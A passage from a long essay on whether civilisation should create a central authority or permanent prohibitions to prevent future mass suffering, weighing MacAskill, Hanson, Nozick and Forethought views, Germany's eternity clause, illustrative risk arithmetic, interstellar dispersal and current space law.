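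Stagnation would be a much smaller loss than tyranny, and some people might accept it in exchange for safety. But a civilisation that could last for trillions of years would lose an enormous amount by remaining at half its potential. Stagnation would also leave mistakes about suffering uncorrected if the authority discouraged the research that might expose them.

### One ruler in place of many

An authority set up to prevent cruelty everywhere could also inflict it everywhere. If a thousand independent rulers each control one star system, and each has a 1 per cent chance of devoting it to cruelty, about ten systems will be devoted to cruelty. If a single ruler with the same 1 per cent chance controls all thousand, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will be and a 1 per cent chance that all will.

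The expected number of cruel systems is ten in both cases, so people who simply add up good and bad will be indifferent between them. Some of the thousand will almost certainly be cruel, so someone who wants a future with no mass suffering at all should prefer the single ruler. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the very worst outcome should prefer the thousand.

With many rulers, neighbours may be able to bargain with an offender or rescue some victims, while the victims of a universal authority have nobody to appeal to. On the other hand, people might choose a single ruler with great care, whereas a thousand rulers would come to power by chance. If that care reduced the probability of cruelty from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the expected number of cruel systems among the thousand would fall from ten to one. But the position would also attract the people who should never hold it, and they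 would need to succeed only once to control every system.

Suffering minds on computers would be particularly easy to control. 80,000 Hours suggests that a regime ruling over simulated beings could reset the simulation to a moment before its leaders lost control. If the inhabitants of a simulated city rebelled, the regime could restore a copy saved the day before and arrest the organisers. The inhabitants would not remember the rebellion, and the regime could repeat this any number of times. Caplan thinks rivals have weakened past regimes in two ways, but neither would help these inhabitants.

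The rulers could cause great suffering without being sadists. 80,000 Hours also describes a "digital totalitarianism" in which a state denies AI systems any rights and uses them for national goals in ways that make them suffer. If those systems did most of a civilisation's work, one false belief about whether they can suffer could lead to most victims being AI systems. A single authority could apply that belief to every machine within its reach. With a thousand independent governments, some would probably disagree, and their example might give others reason to reconsider.

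### Hanson's criticism of MacAskill

MacAskill wants to prevent premature lock-in, but Hanson thinks his proposed remedy could cause it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) argues that MacAskill mixes up two ways values might stop changing. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and suppresses every deviation. In the other, competition in a stable environment gradually makes the fittest values the most common, without anyone taking over.

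Hanson finds the takeover unlikely. MacAskill stresses that AI could be immortal, since people could copy it to new machines indefinitely. Hanson replies that immortality guarantees neither stability nor victory. Cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever in principle, but in practice it decays. Hanson thinks something close to what MacAskill describes could happen only if a single AI rapidly became more capable than the rest of humanity combined, and he has long doubted that this will happen. He thinks even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years.

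MacAskill aims his remedies mostly at competition. He favours a long reflection, a period safe from catastrophe in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps, and thinks it could be worth spending many centuries on this. He also suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, just as competition law stops one firm from dominating a market.

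Enforcing such a limit would take considerable power. An organisation would have to count each country's population, decide how to respond when a country exceeded its limit, and be able to prevail over even the strongest country. If the limit covered digital people, it would also need access to every large computer. An organisation able to do all this could enforce many other rules. During a long reflection, it would have to restrain anyone who wanted to settle space early, and it could keep extending the reflection by claiming that people were not ready.

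Hanson therefore fears that a power strong enough to regulate competition could fix values itself, and he thinks MacAskill does not consider this risk. He accepts that competition may eventually make values converge, but guesses that they would converge much faster under central regulation. He also suspects that many supporters of regulation are confident they already know the best values and fear those values would lose a fair contest, though he credits MacAskill with being less sure.

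The main reply is that unconstrained competition also fixes values, without anyone choosing them. MacAskill argues that under complete laissez-faire, cultural evolution would determine the future, and the ideologies that produced the greatest military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress all others. If so, Hanson's two processes are not really alternatives, since competition could end with the winner of a war becoming the central authority that people had refused to create.

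Hanson's doubts about a takeover also count against part of his own warning. If organisations rarely keep the same values for long, a central regulator probably won't either, and it would struggle to keep everyone else's values fixed permanently. But a regulator whose values changed could still do lasting damage, because if it had already eliminated every alternative way of life, it might have nothing left to restore.

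MacAskill and Hanson also disagree about whether reflection would improve values. MacAskill believes that moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has been a large force in changing values so far. The British campaign against slavery gives each of them some support. Its pamphlets and petitions changed many minds, but the people they persuaded also had other reasons to join, and no committee had planned the circumstances.

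Hanson identifies a real danger in MacAskill's remedy but does not estimate its size. A weak international norm might do little to limit competition and pose little threat. Both men's worries become more serious as regulation becomes more effective, because stopping a determined competitor takes more power than discouraging a reluctant one.

### Comparing the two risks

Suppose, for illustration, that the future is worth 80 under a sound central authority that prevents every disaster, and −200 under an authority that goes bad. Without central constraint, the future is worth 100 if no disaster comes and −100 if one does. The future is worth less than 100 under a sound authority because even good rules have drawbacks.

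Let *p* be the probability that the authority goes bad and *q* the probability of disaster without one. The expected value of central constraint is

80(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 80 − 280*p*,

and the expected value of an unconstrained future is

100(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 100 − 200*q*.

Central constraint is better when *p*, the authority's chance of going bad, is less than (10*q* − 1)/14, where *q* is the risk of disaster without it. If *q* is 50 per cent, *p* has to be below 29 per cent, and if *q* is 20 per cent, *p* has to be below 7 per cent. If *q* is under 10 per cent, even an authority that could never go bad would not be worth having.

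Other assumptions about the outcomes give very different thresholds. Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable *p* if *q* is 20% | Highest acceptable *p* if *q* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 7% | 29% |
| Stagnation lowers the value of a sound authority to 50 | None | 20% |
| A sound authority only halves the risk of disaster | 0.8% | 15% |
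| A bad authority yields −1,000 | 2% | 7% |
| A disaster yields −1,000 | 71% | Any |

Nobody knows *p* or *q*. Caplan's 5 per cent includes the possibility that no world government ever forms, so it is not an estimate of *p*. If all the danger he describes came from a world government, and the chance of one forming were 25 per cent, the chance of long-lasting totalitarianism under it would be 20 per cent. If the chance of one forming were 50 per cent, the figure would be 10 per cent. Neither figure includes the chance that an uncorrupted authority would enforce a terrible moral error.

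Estimates of *q* are no more certain. Stone's estimate for galaxy-ending risks ranged from 20 to 70 per cent. If *q* were in that range, the highest acceptable *p* would vary from 7 to 43 per cent. But Stone's estimate is for destruction, which many people would value at about zero, not −100. There is no comparable estimate for mass suffering without a common rule.

The values assigned to the outcomes are just as uncertain, and they depend partly on ethics. The −200 for a bad authority might be an average over very different cases. If 99 out of 100 bad authorities yielded −100 and the other yielded −10,100, the average would be −200, and about half of it would come from the one rare case. Someone who thought that case was ten times rarer would get an average of about −110, and would accept a higher chance of the authority going bad.

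The two probabilities may also be linked. Technology that lets a small group destroy a civilisation could make monitoring more intrusive, and so raise both *q* and the damage a corrupt authority could do. Fear can also raise people's estimate of *q* even if the real danger has not changed. In the original example, persuading people that the risk of disaster is 50 per cent instead of 20 makes them willing to accept about four times as great a chance of a bad authority. People who want power therefore have an incentive to exaggerate the risk. Caplan believes that doomsday fears could create a world government in this way, and that uniting against a threat might be more dangerous than the threat itself.

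## Fixing a few prohibitions and leaving the rest open

The risk of an authority going bad may depend on how much it controls. An authority that enforces a complete set of values has to judge every use of resources, and it preserves all its founders' mistakes. Several writers therefore prefer a compromise in which civilisation makes a few rules permanent and leaves everything else open to change.

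### Five versions of the compromise

Bostrom describes a singleton that enforces only a few background conditions, such as basic security. He thinks a singleton need not behave like a large human bureaucracy, micromanaging and expanding its own powers. The singleton's inhabitants or their representatives could decide its goals, and could then change what it enforces. He adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep many different societies going, so that a failing one could learn from better neighbours. But these societies would exist only as long as the singleton allowed them to.

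In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A vote could then change the institution's rules, but a coup or a gradual drift in its goals could not. People who are very unsure what they want could fix only the conditions under which later generations deliberate.

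Fixing even a few prohibitions requires fixing other things too. Suppose 10 billion people can vote and repealing a rule takes two thirds of the votes. If minds on computers can vote too, a faction could make 20 billion copies of one supporter and win. To prevent this, the founders would have to decide permanently who counts as a voter, which is a large moral question. If people can also change the rules through moral reflection, someone has to certify that they changed their minds by reflecting and not under pressure.

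The philosopher Robert Nozick made an earlier and more libertarian proposal in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one society could be best for everybody, so he imagined a framework in which people form whatever communities they like. A community can be as strict as its members accept, provided they are free to leave. A central authority protects that freedom and stops communities from invading one another. Each community can change its own rules, but no majority may vote away anyone's basic rights. Nozick saw that children were a difficult case, because they need to know what alternatives exist. Minds held captive on a computer are a harder case, because their owner can hide the outside world from them and controls whether they can leave.

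Ord's plan has three phases, quoted in *What is existential security?*: reach a state where existential risk is low and stays low, hold a long reflection, and then achieve humanity's potential. The first phase requires lasting safeguards, while the second only postpones irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) lists proposed lengths for the reflection, from centuries to millions of years. In an interview excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, with as little locked in as possible.

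MacAskill has since proposed a more general idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a stage at which society is heading towards one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but would still benefit from a good education. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, a wide range of remaining options, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He leaves open who could revise the list.

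These proposals would lead to different outcomes if, thousands of years from now, most people wanted to use workers who suffer. Nozick's framework would forbid it, but only if the workers counted as people with rights. An institution that answered to voters would allow it unless its founders had barred votes on the question. A long reflection might delay the decision without settling it. None of the five includes a specific ban on mass suffering, so anyone who wants one would have to add it.

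Lukas Gloor gives a reason not to leave the matter to later reflection, in a passage that MichaelA also reprints. He argues that if careful and modest altruists end up controlling the future, they will already have averted most bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from cases that pass a point of no return before compassionate people gain control. A plan that relies on reflection would help least in those cases.

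### Testing a sample rule

A short ban might read, "No one may create minds that suffer intensely and without their consent." Most people would probably agree with it, but it is hard to apply.

A farmer who breeds chickens creates minds, if chickens have minds, and chickens cannot consent. Whether the farmer breaks the rule then depends on what "intensely" means. Someone has to decide whether six weeks in a crowded shed is intense suffering, and whether long discomfort can be as bad as brief agony. The rule also covers only creating minds, so it doesn't prohibit a farm from raising chicks bought from a hatchery, or a person from torturing an animal that already exists.

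The rule also seems to forbid having children, since nobody consents to being born and many people suffer intensely at some point. An interpreter would presumably make an exception for lives that are good overall, but that exception assumes that happiness can make up for agony, which some supporters of the ban deny.

We may not know whether a digital mind can suffer. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain program can, and a company wants to run a billion copies. The expected number of victims is 50 million, though since the copies are identical, the actual number is probably either zero or a billion. An interpreter who ignores probabilities below 10 per cent will allow the program, while one who acts on anything above 1 per cent will forbid it. An interpreter with a very cautious threshold might also forbid a lot of harmless computing.

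Historians might one day want to simulate the past with conscious people in it. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* cites an estimate that the thoughts of every human who has ever lived amount to about 10<sup>36</sup> operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. Such a computer could repeat everything people have ever thought and felt, including during every plague and massacre, a million times a second. A ban on mass suffering should clearly cover this. But a historian might argue that most of the simulated people, if asked, would say they were glad to exist. If that counts as consent, the ban protects only the people who would not say so, and the historian cannot identify them before creating them.

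Consent is also hard to judge when someone seems to have chosen a painful life. Suppose a woman agrees that a copy of her mind will do a week of agonising work, then copies her mind onto a computer. The copy remembers agreeing, but now it is the one in pain and wants to stop. Nozick thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, and an interpreter who agreed with him might make the copy finish the week. Another might insist that consent lasts only as long as the copy can withdraw it. A designer could avoid the problem by building workers that suffer intensely and want to suffer. To forbid that, the interpreter would need a theory of which desires are really a mind's own.

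Whether the rule covers wild animals depends on whether someone is responsible for their existence. It doesn't cover the animals in an ancient forest, however much they suffer, because nobody created them. Settlers who stock an ocean on another planet do create animals. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two of her young survive to breed. If young fish can suffer, the settlers may have broken the rule on an enormous scale. Restoring a wetland on Earth falls somewhere between these cases. The rule treats identical animals differently depending on how they came to exist, which is reasonable if its purpose is to regulate conduct, but odd if its purpose is to reduce suffering.

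An interpreter has to know what has a mind, how to compare pains, what counts as consent and who is responsible for the result to reach any of these verdicts. People who agree on the wording may disagree about all of this. The founders can leave these questions to the interpreter, who would then decide a large part of morality, or answer them in advance and lock in a large part of their own moral views.

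Another option is to prohibit only the clearest cases, such as deliberately torturing minds like ours, and leave the rest to ordinary law. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that many groups would agree some catastrophes should never happen even once. A narrower ban would involve fewer disputed values, but it would leave out farmed animals and programs whose capacity to suffer is uncertain, which might account for most of the suffering.

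### What constitutions do about change

Germany already has a version of this compromise. Article 79 of its constitution, the Basic Law (English translation provided by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection), requires amendments to win two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Paragraph 3, known as the eternity clause, prohibits any amendment affecting the division of the country into states, their participation in principle in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Tatsachen über Deutschland's *Inviolable* explains that these articles cover human dignity and principles such as democracy and the rule of law, and that politicians have amended the constitution many times since 1949.

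The Basic Law is also hard to change by stealth. Parliament can amend it only by a law that expressly changes its text. A government cannot use the special procedure for passing laws in a legislative emergency to amend or suspend it.

But judges can disagree about what a permanent clause prohibits. In 1998 the German parliament amended the constitution to let the police bug private homes. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 2004, although it found much of the law applying it unconstitutional. Two of the eight judges thought the amendment itself violated human dignity and was therefore void.

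The eternity clause is also limited by what its drafters considered important. They protected human dignity in 1949, but parliament did not make animal protection a duty of the state until 2002, when it amended Article 20a. It could do so because most of the constitution remained open to change. But the eternity clause does not cover Article 20a, so a later two-thirds majority could remove that protection. Under Article 146, the whole constitution lapses if the German people freely adopt a new one, and lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution would have to keep the permanent principles.

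American history shows that people can entrench the wrong things. The United States Constitution originally prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred it from interfering with slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the country abolished slavery by a different amendment. If the 1861 amendment had been ratified and courts had treated it as binding, abolition would have required violating the Constitution.

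Making a ban harder to repeal also makes its errors harder to correct. Suppose, for illustration, that under majority rule a ban has a 10 per cent chance per century of wrongful repeal, while people have an 80 per cent chance per century of correcting a known drafting error. A supermajority requirement lowers these chances to 1 and 20 per cent. Under a third rule, the chances start at 1 and 20 per cent but fall by a tenth each century, because each generation makes change harder.

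| Rule for changing the ban | Chance that people correct an original error within 1,000 years | Chance that the ban survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Over 99.9% | 0.003% |
| Fixed supermajority | 89% | 37% |
| Supermajority that becomes harder to reach | 75% | 90% |
| No change allowed | 0% | 100% |

The third rule does well because people find most original errors early, while the danger of repeal never goes away. Its falling rate comes from Ord's example about existential risk, quoted in *What is existential security?*. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests that people could first make society stable in other ways, and become less willing to change their values only as they grew more confident in them.

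The third rule makes it hard to correct errors that appear late. If people discover a new kind of suffering mind after 5,000 years, they have only about a 1 per cent chance of ever extending the ban to it. Supermajority rules also usually protect minorities who can vote against a change, but captive minds would have no vote and would depend entirely on people who do.

Sunset clauses make a law expire unless legislators renew it. *Beyond Existential Risk* favours reauthorisation clauses for major treaties, particularly those on digital rights and space resources, so that one generation's choices do not become permanent by default. Such a clause is dangerous in a ban on suffering, because opponents can end the ban by blocking its renewal. The United States banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994 for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

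Expiry dates might work better for the enforcer's powers than for the ban. A power to search computers could expire every ten years unless renewed, while the prohibition stayed in force. But legislators might refuse to renew the power, which would leave offenders with little to fear, or they might renew it automatically. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave several surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005, then extended some of them repeatedly until 2020.

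### Locking something in to prevent lock-in

MacAskill recognises that keeping the future open may require lock-in. He calls this the lock-in paradox in a passage quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, where he says that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

This would be a contradiction only if the aim were to lock in nothing. Suppose a civilisation could adopt any of a thousand constitutions, 50 of which would make a tyrant's values permanent. Banning those 50 leaves 950, and people can keep switching among them. Without the ban, the civilisation may eventually adopt one of the 50 and be unable to switch to any other. The ban is still a form of lock-in, but it removes far fewer possibilities than it preserves.

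*AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to think that a completely open future would not stay open. If there is even a small fixed chance each year of entering a state with no exit, such as permanent tyranny, then entering one eventually becomes very likely. Making such states permanently unlikely is itself a form of lock-in. The choice is therefore between less and more lock-in, although people may disagree about how to measure it.

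The rule that protects the ban also needs protection. Germany's eternity clause does not list itself among the provisions that parliament may not amend, so a two-thirds majority might try to delete the clause and then abolish democracy by a second amendment. Most German constitutional lawyers think this would be unlawful. Adding another clause to protect the first would only raise the same question about the new one. A permanent rule ultimately depends on judges, soldiers or machines refusing to help remove it.

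Hanson argues that the long reflection would require far more lock-in than its supporters realise. In the essay excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he says that many small choices, made by different people over time, add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks it would deserve the name "world government". People would also get used to a static world. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could keep vetoing its end, and the reflection might last forever.

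A commenter replied that a reflection could permit changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. The answer was that reversibility depends on how much effort and loss one will accept, and that if one accepts enough, perhaps only total extinction is irreversible. Another commenter doubted that people would accept the restrictions. He could not imagine a society that funded research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding, for the next thousand years, any treatment that prolonged life beyond 120.

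Stocker objects that people would have to decide many of the questions meant for the reflection before it could begin. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, and keeping 500 generations committed to the project might require much longer lives, but whether to have a world government and whether to extend lives are both among those questions. Some groups would also gain by settling space before the reflection ended, and perhaps only authoritarian institutions could stop them. EA Forum's *Long reflection* adds that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open conflict so often that treating them as separate stages may not make sense.

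The reflection might also produce worse thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who misunderstand the world do badly in war, trade and engineering. In a society with little competition or growth, beliefs might spread because they are enjoyable or bring status, and people might use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share of a fixed total. The essay suggests reflecting while civilisation grows and settles space. But its evidence is mostly anecdotal, and competition has often rewarded terrible practices, including slavery.

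A faster reflection would avoid some of these problems. In a note to *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares prefers a short reflection if that is enough, and suggests that uploaded humans or AI systems could do much of the work quickly. Minds running a million times faster than ours would do 10,000 years of thinking in less than four days. Stocker replies that people would still have to build the machines first. If building them meant creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, the philosophers whose society was built this way might defend the practice, as Aristotle defended slavery.

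Most of these objections are much weaker against a short list of prohibitions. Hanson's argument depends on how many ordinary changes are irreversible, and a ban on creating suffering minds would still allow most of those changes. Stocker's point about the order of decisions still applies, because people would have to decide what counts as suffering before they had reflected on it at length.

### Whether a narrow power stays narrow

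A narrow rule may still need an enforcer with very broad powers. To apply the sample rule, the enforcer must be able to inspect every large computer, understand the programs running on it and shut them down against the owner's will. With the same powers, it could read digital dissidents' thoughts and switch the dissidents off. It must also defend itself against anyone who wants to disable it, so it has to watch for weapons, conspiracies and hidden factories. Because only its instructions are narrow, whoever can change them may gain complete control.

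One reply is to divide these powers. Suppose one body finds offences, a second judges them and a third acts, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance per century of becoming corrupt. The chance that all three become corrupt in a given century is 0.1 per cent. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to do its part, the chance that at least one refuses and leaves the victims without help is about 27 per cent. The risks may also not be independent, since a single flaw could corrupt all three bodies if they use the same AI.

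Founders can also make the use of force easier to stop than to start. Under Article 87a of Germany's constitution, the government may in certain emergencies use the army to help the police against armed insurgents, but it must stop if either chamber of parliament demands it. A similar rule would limit an enforcer that exceeded its task, but it would also let offenders protect themselves by winning over just one chamber.

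Another reply is to build enforcers that can do only one job. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI systems which are not general agents could help stabilise institutions, because their limited scope could make them more predictable to their creators. This is plausible for a device that detects one kind of explosive, but much less so for a ban on suffering, because an enforcer that understands pain and consent well enough to decide the test cases has a very general understanding. A simpler detector could recognise only known types of program, so an offender could evade it by writing a new type.

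Public verification would let anyone check the enforcer's code and its records of every intervention. People could then discover abuse early, and the risk of exposure might deter it. But skilled programmers can hide a flaw from expert inspectors, and publishing the detection methods would help offenders evade them. The records might also contain the private thoughts of minds the enforcer had inspected. Above all, discovering abuse does not stop it unless somebody can cut off the enforcer's power, so verification is of little use without divided control.

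These safeguards can make abuse less likely, but if they fail, the enforcer can do almost as much harm as one with a broad mandate. In the earlier comparison, a future under a sound authority was worth 80. Suppose a narrow mandate raises that to 95, because people keep more of their freedom, and the other figures stay the same. If the risk of disaster without an authority is 50 per cent, the highest acceptable chance of corruption rises only from 29 to 32 per cent. If the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, the highest acceptable chance rises from 7 to 12 per cent. Most of the benefit of a narrow mandate would therefore have to come from making corruption less likely.

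## When a constraint would have to be set

Even a well-designed constraint may come too late if many groups of colonists have already set off in different directions, because they may never be able to coordinate again. For this reason, *AGI and Lock-in* lists their dispersal alongside human extinction as a lock-in event. It can happen without anyone intending it, if enough groups leave. But a rule adopted early enough to bind them all might be a mistake that nobody can undo.

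### Dispersal as a point of no return

Groups that are moving apart find it harder and harder to talk, because every message has to chase its recipient. Suppose two fleets leave the Sun in opposite directions at a fraction *v* of the speed of light. If one fleet sends the other a question *t* years after departure, the answer comes back

*t* × ((1 + *v*)/(1 − *v*))<sup>2</sup>

years after departure. For a question sent in year 100, the answer arrives in year 149 if the fleets travel at a tenth of the speed of light, in year 900 at half the speed of light, and in year 36,100 at nine tenths. Before leaving, the same people could have negotiated face to face.

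Stone therefore thinks a system of governance able to prevent galaxy-ending disasters has to exist before interstellar colonisation begins. The first mission might start a self-sustaining expansion, and its descendants might never accept a rule invented after the mission left. A reader replied that humanity would almost certainly build a superintelligence before an interstellar civilisation existed, and that the superintelligence could then govern it. Stone agreed about the order of events, but said the important moment is when expansion becomes inevitable. That could happen before superintelligence, since less capable AI might speed up technology enough to launch a mission.

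He also acknowledges that a launch may not be the last chance, because later ships could overtake the first ones. A ship travelling at 5 per cent of the speed of light takes 200 years to reach a star ten light-years away. A ship travelling at 50 per cent takes 20 years, so it could leave 180 years later and arrive at the same time. If the first ship travels to the same star at 90 per cent of the speed of light and the pursuer at 99 per cent, the pursuer has to leave within about a year. Overtaking the settlers would not make them obey, particularly if their new system is easy to defend.

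MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), calculate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light, enough to send one to each reachable galaxy, would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. With perfect efficiency, about 14 seconds of the Sun's output would be enough. But nobody could collect that much energy without enormous industry in space, so the decisive date might be when somebody builds that industry.

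Stone guesses that the contest for the long-term future has a 70 per cent chance of ending on Earth and a 30 per cent chance of ending around the Sun, with almost no chance of remaining open until the interstellar stage. In his model, self-replicating factories build solar collectors that power more factories. After four years, a project that began with $500 million would be about 80 times larger, so a rival would need $40 billion to catch up. These figures depend heavily on how fast the factories copy themselves, which nobody knows. If he is roughly right, a treaty signed just before the first interstellar launch would come too late to influence who controls the launches.

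### What could become permanent before anyone leaves

In a Forethought paper on path-dependence, MacAskill responds to the view that the effects of present choices, other than extinction, will "wash out" over time. He describes several developments that could make early choices last.

AI enforcement could lock in a constitution or a treaty. Leaders would put military and police machines under an AGI trained to enforce the text, and reload the original AGI from time to time to check its successors. MacAskill compares reloading it to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. One country could do this within its own borders, and two rivals could do it for a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey the treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such a treaty could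 remain in force even after both sides regretted it.

Immortality could keep the same people in power permanently. Forethought gives the example of Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. The copies matter more than the longer life, because they replace the colleagues and soldiers who might have overthrown him. Long life would also give selfish rulers a new reason to entrench themselves, since they would expect to enjoy the benefits indefinitely.

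People could also lock in values by choosing what new minds want. A dictator would not need to spy on subjects who were created to love the regime. Even without a dictator, parents and companies could lock in the moral views of their time if they all gave those views to new minds. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly as older scientists die and a new generation takes over. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work similarly, and that designing new minds could end it. Existing people might also alter their own desires. Someone who chose to want to obey a religious teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would probably never undo the change.

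If star systems are easy to defend, their first owners can keep them indefinitely, so the method of allocation matters a great deal. "Finders keepers" rewards whoever is most powerful when settlement starts, an auction rewards whoever is richest, and a procedure based on a principle would preserve any mistake in that principle. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) asks whether owners should be free to create beings that suffer terribly. If not, the allocation may be the last good opportunity to prohibit this, because nobody will yet have reached the territory and prepared to defend it.

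A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the paper, doubted that any of this would settle the future. The reader argued that if several immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values fought one another, natural selection would continue, and the outcome would be no more predictable than the evolution of life on Earth. This is a good objection to the claim that immortality or loyal AI alone would settle the future. It is weaker if each rival's territory is secure, because the rivals would then have little chance of eliminating one another.

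MacAskill expects about a third of the variance in the future's possible value to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. His timing depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates research, including research on AI itself. In the August 2025 summary, he put the chance of one starting within ten years at over one in three, but gave no calculation for this forecast.

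If he is right, leaders may have very little time to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

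### The case for waiting

The same shortage of time is a reason not to make permanent rules in a hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists quantum gravity, consciousness and ethics among the subjects people know they do not fully understand, and anyone who wrote a permanent rule today would have to guess about all three. A better theory of consciousness could show which programs a ban on suffering should protect. Better physics could show whether vacuum decay is possible, and so whether anyone needs an absolute rule against causing it. Progress in ethics might change how people weigh suffering against happiness.

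Later decision-makers might also have much better advice. Forethought singles out AI rights and the use of space resources as questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle. But if a dictator takes power during the delay, the eventual decision may be worse, because a dictator doesn't have to listen to opposing arguments. Waiting is most valuable if power remains divided and people can still disagree openly.

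Early rules also tend to favour whoever is already powerful. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Russia's territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and that the modern Russian state still benefits from that expansion. A space treaty written today would probably reflect the interests of the few countries and companies that can launch large payloads.

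Having no treaty could favour them even more. The default, which Forethought calls "seizers keepers", is that whoever takes a resource first holds it indefinitely. Forethought expects widespread settlement to begin perhaps only a few years after people realise it is near. So people who want to postpone the final decision need an early agreement that nobody will claim anything in the meantime.

Such an agreement is easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. Suppose ten countries each think they have a 10 per cent chance of taking everything. An equal division gives each the same expected share without the risk of getting nothing. Once one country has a 90 per cent chance, accepting an equal division would mean giving up most of what it expects to win. Waiting can improve the content of a rule, but countries may no longer be willing to accept any rule by then.

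### Raising stability in steps

A middle course is to make society more stable gradually while leaving its final values open. *AGI and Lock-in* gives three reasons why this is easier than doing everything at once. People can spread the expense over many years, learn how to build more stable institutions as they go, and decide later what to preserve. They might begin by preventing wars and coups, then spend centuries working out which moral rules deserve the same protection.

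The main objection is that people might pass the point of no return without noticing. MacAskill, in his path-dependence paper for Forethought, describes a world government whose leaders can probably keep power for ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Moral norms can become locked in the same way, if the world starts with a few minimal ones that lead to much more extensive ones.

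Suppose the leaders have a 5 per cent chance of losing power in the first ten years, and the risk halves in each later period, although each period is twice as long. Their chance of never losing power is

(1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.025)(1 − 0.0125)…,

or about 90 per cent. An observer who knew these figures would consider their rule close to permanent from the first day, while everyone else might think they had accepted a ten-year emergency.

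*AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to think there might never be a definite moment when anyone chose permanence. If AI makes political change much faster, people may need far more stable institutions just to live out their natural lives in safety. They would then pay for central enforcement of treaties and continuous checks on important AI systems. Once those were in place, making them last a hundred times longer might take little extra effort.

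Expiry dates would at least force people to choose. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Other countries joined partly because the first terms were temporary. Thomas Jefferson went further and argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years.

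Calendar dates could be a poor way to set when a law expires if most citizens are digital, because 19 years would feel like 19 million to minds running a million times faster than ours. Forethought therefore suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead. Either kind of expiry is useful only if somebody can make the enforcer stop, and an enforcer that became unbeatable during its first term could ignore the limit.

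### What space law already settles

The most important existing rules are in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose parties include the United States, Russia and China. Article I makes outer space free for all states to explore and use. Article II forbids states to appropriate any part of it by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Neither article is limited to the solar system, so on paper no party may claim a planet around another star. According to the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), states are also responsible for what their private companies do in space and liable for damage their space objects cause.

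The treaty leaves it unclear whether taking resources counts as appropriation. A company that surrounded a star with solar collectors could use all its light without claiming to own the star. Since 2015, American law has allowed citizens to own resources they extract from asteroids. The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, state that extraction does not inherently amount to national appropriation. Many more countries have signed since, but China and Russia have not.

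The Accords are a political commitment with no legal force, so a government can abandon them at any time. They cover civil activities on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, and in some nearby regions of space, but not the settlement of other stars. They allow "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should avoid harmful interference. These zones are supposed to be temporary, but one around a mine that operated for a century would exclude competitors for that century.

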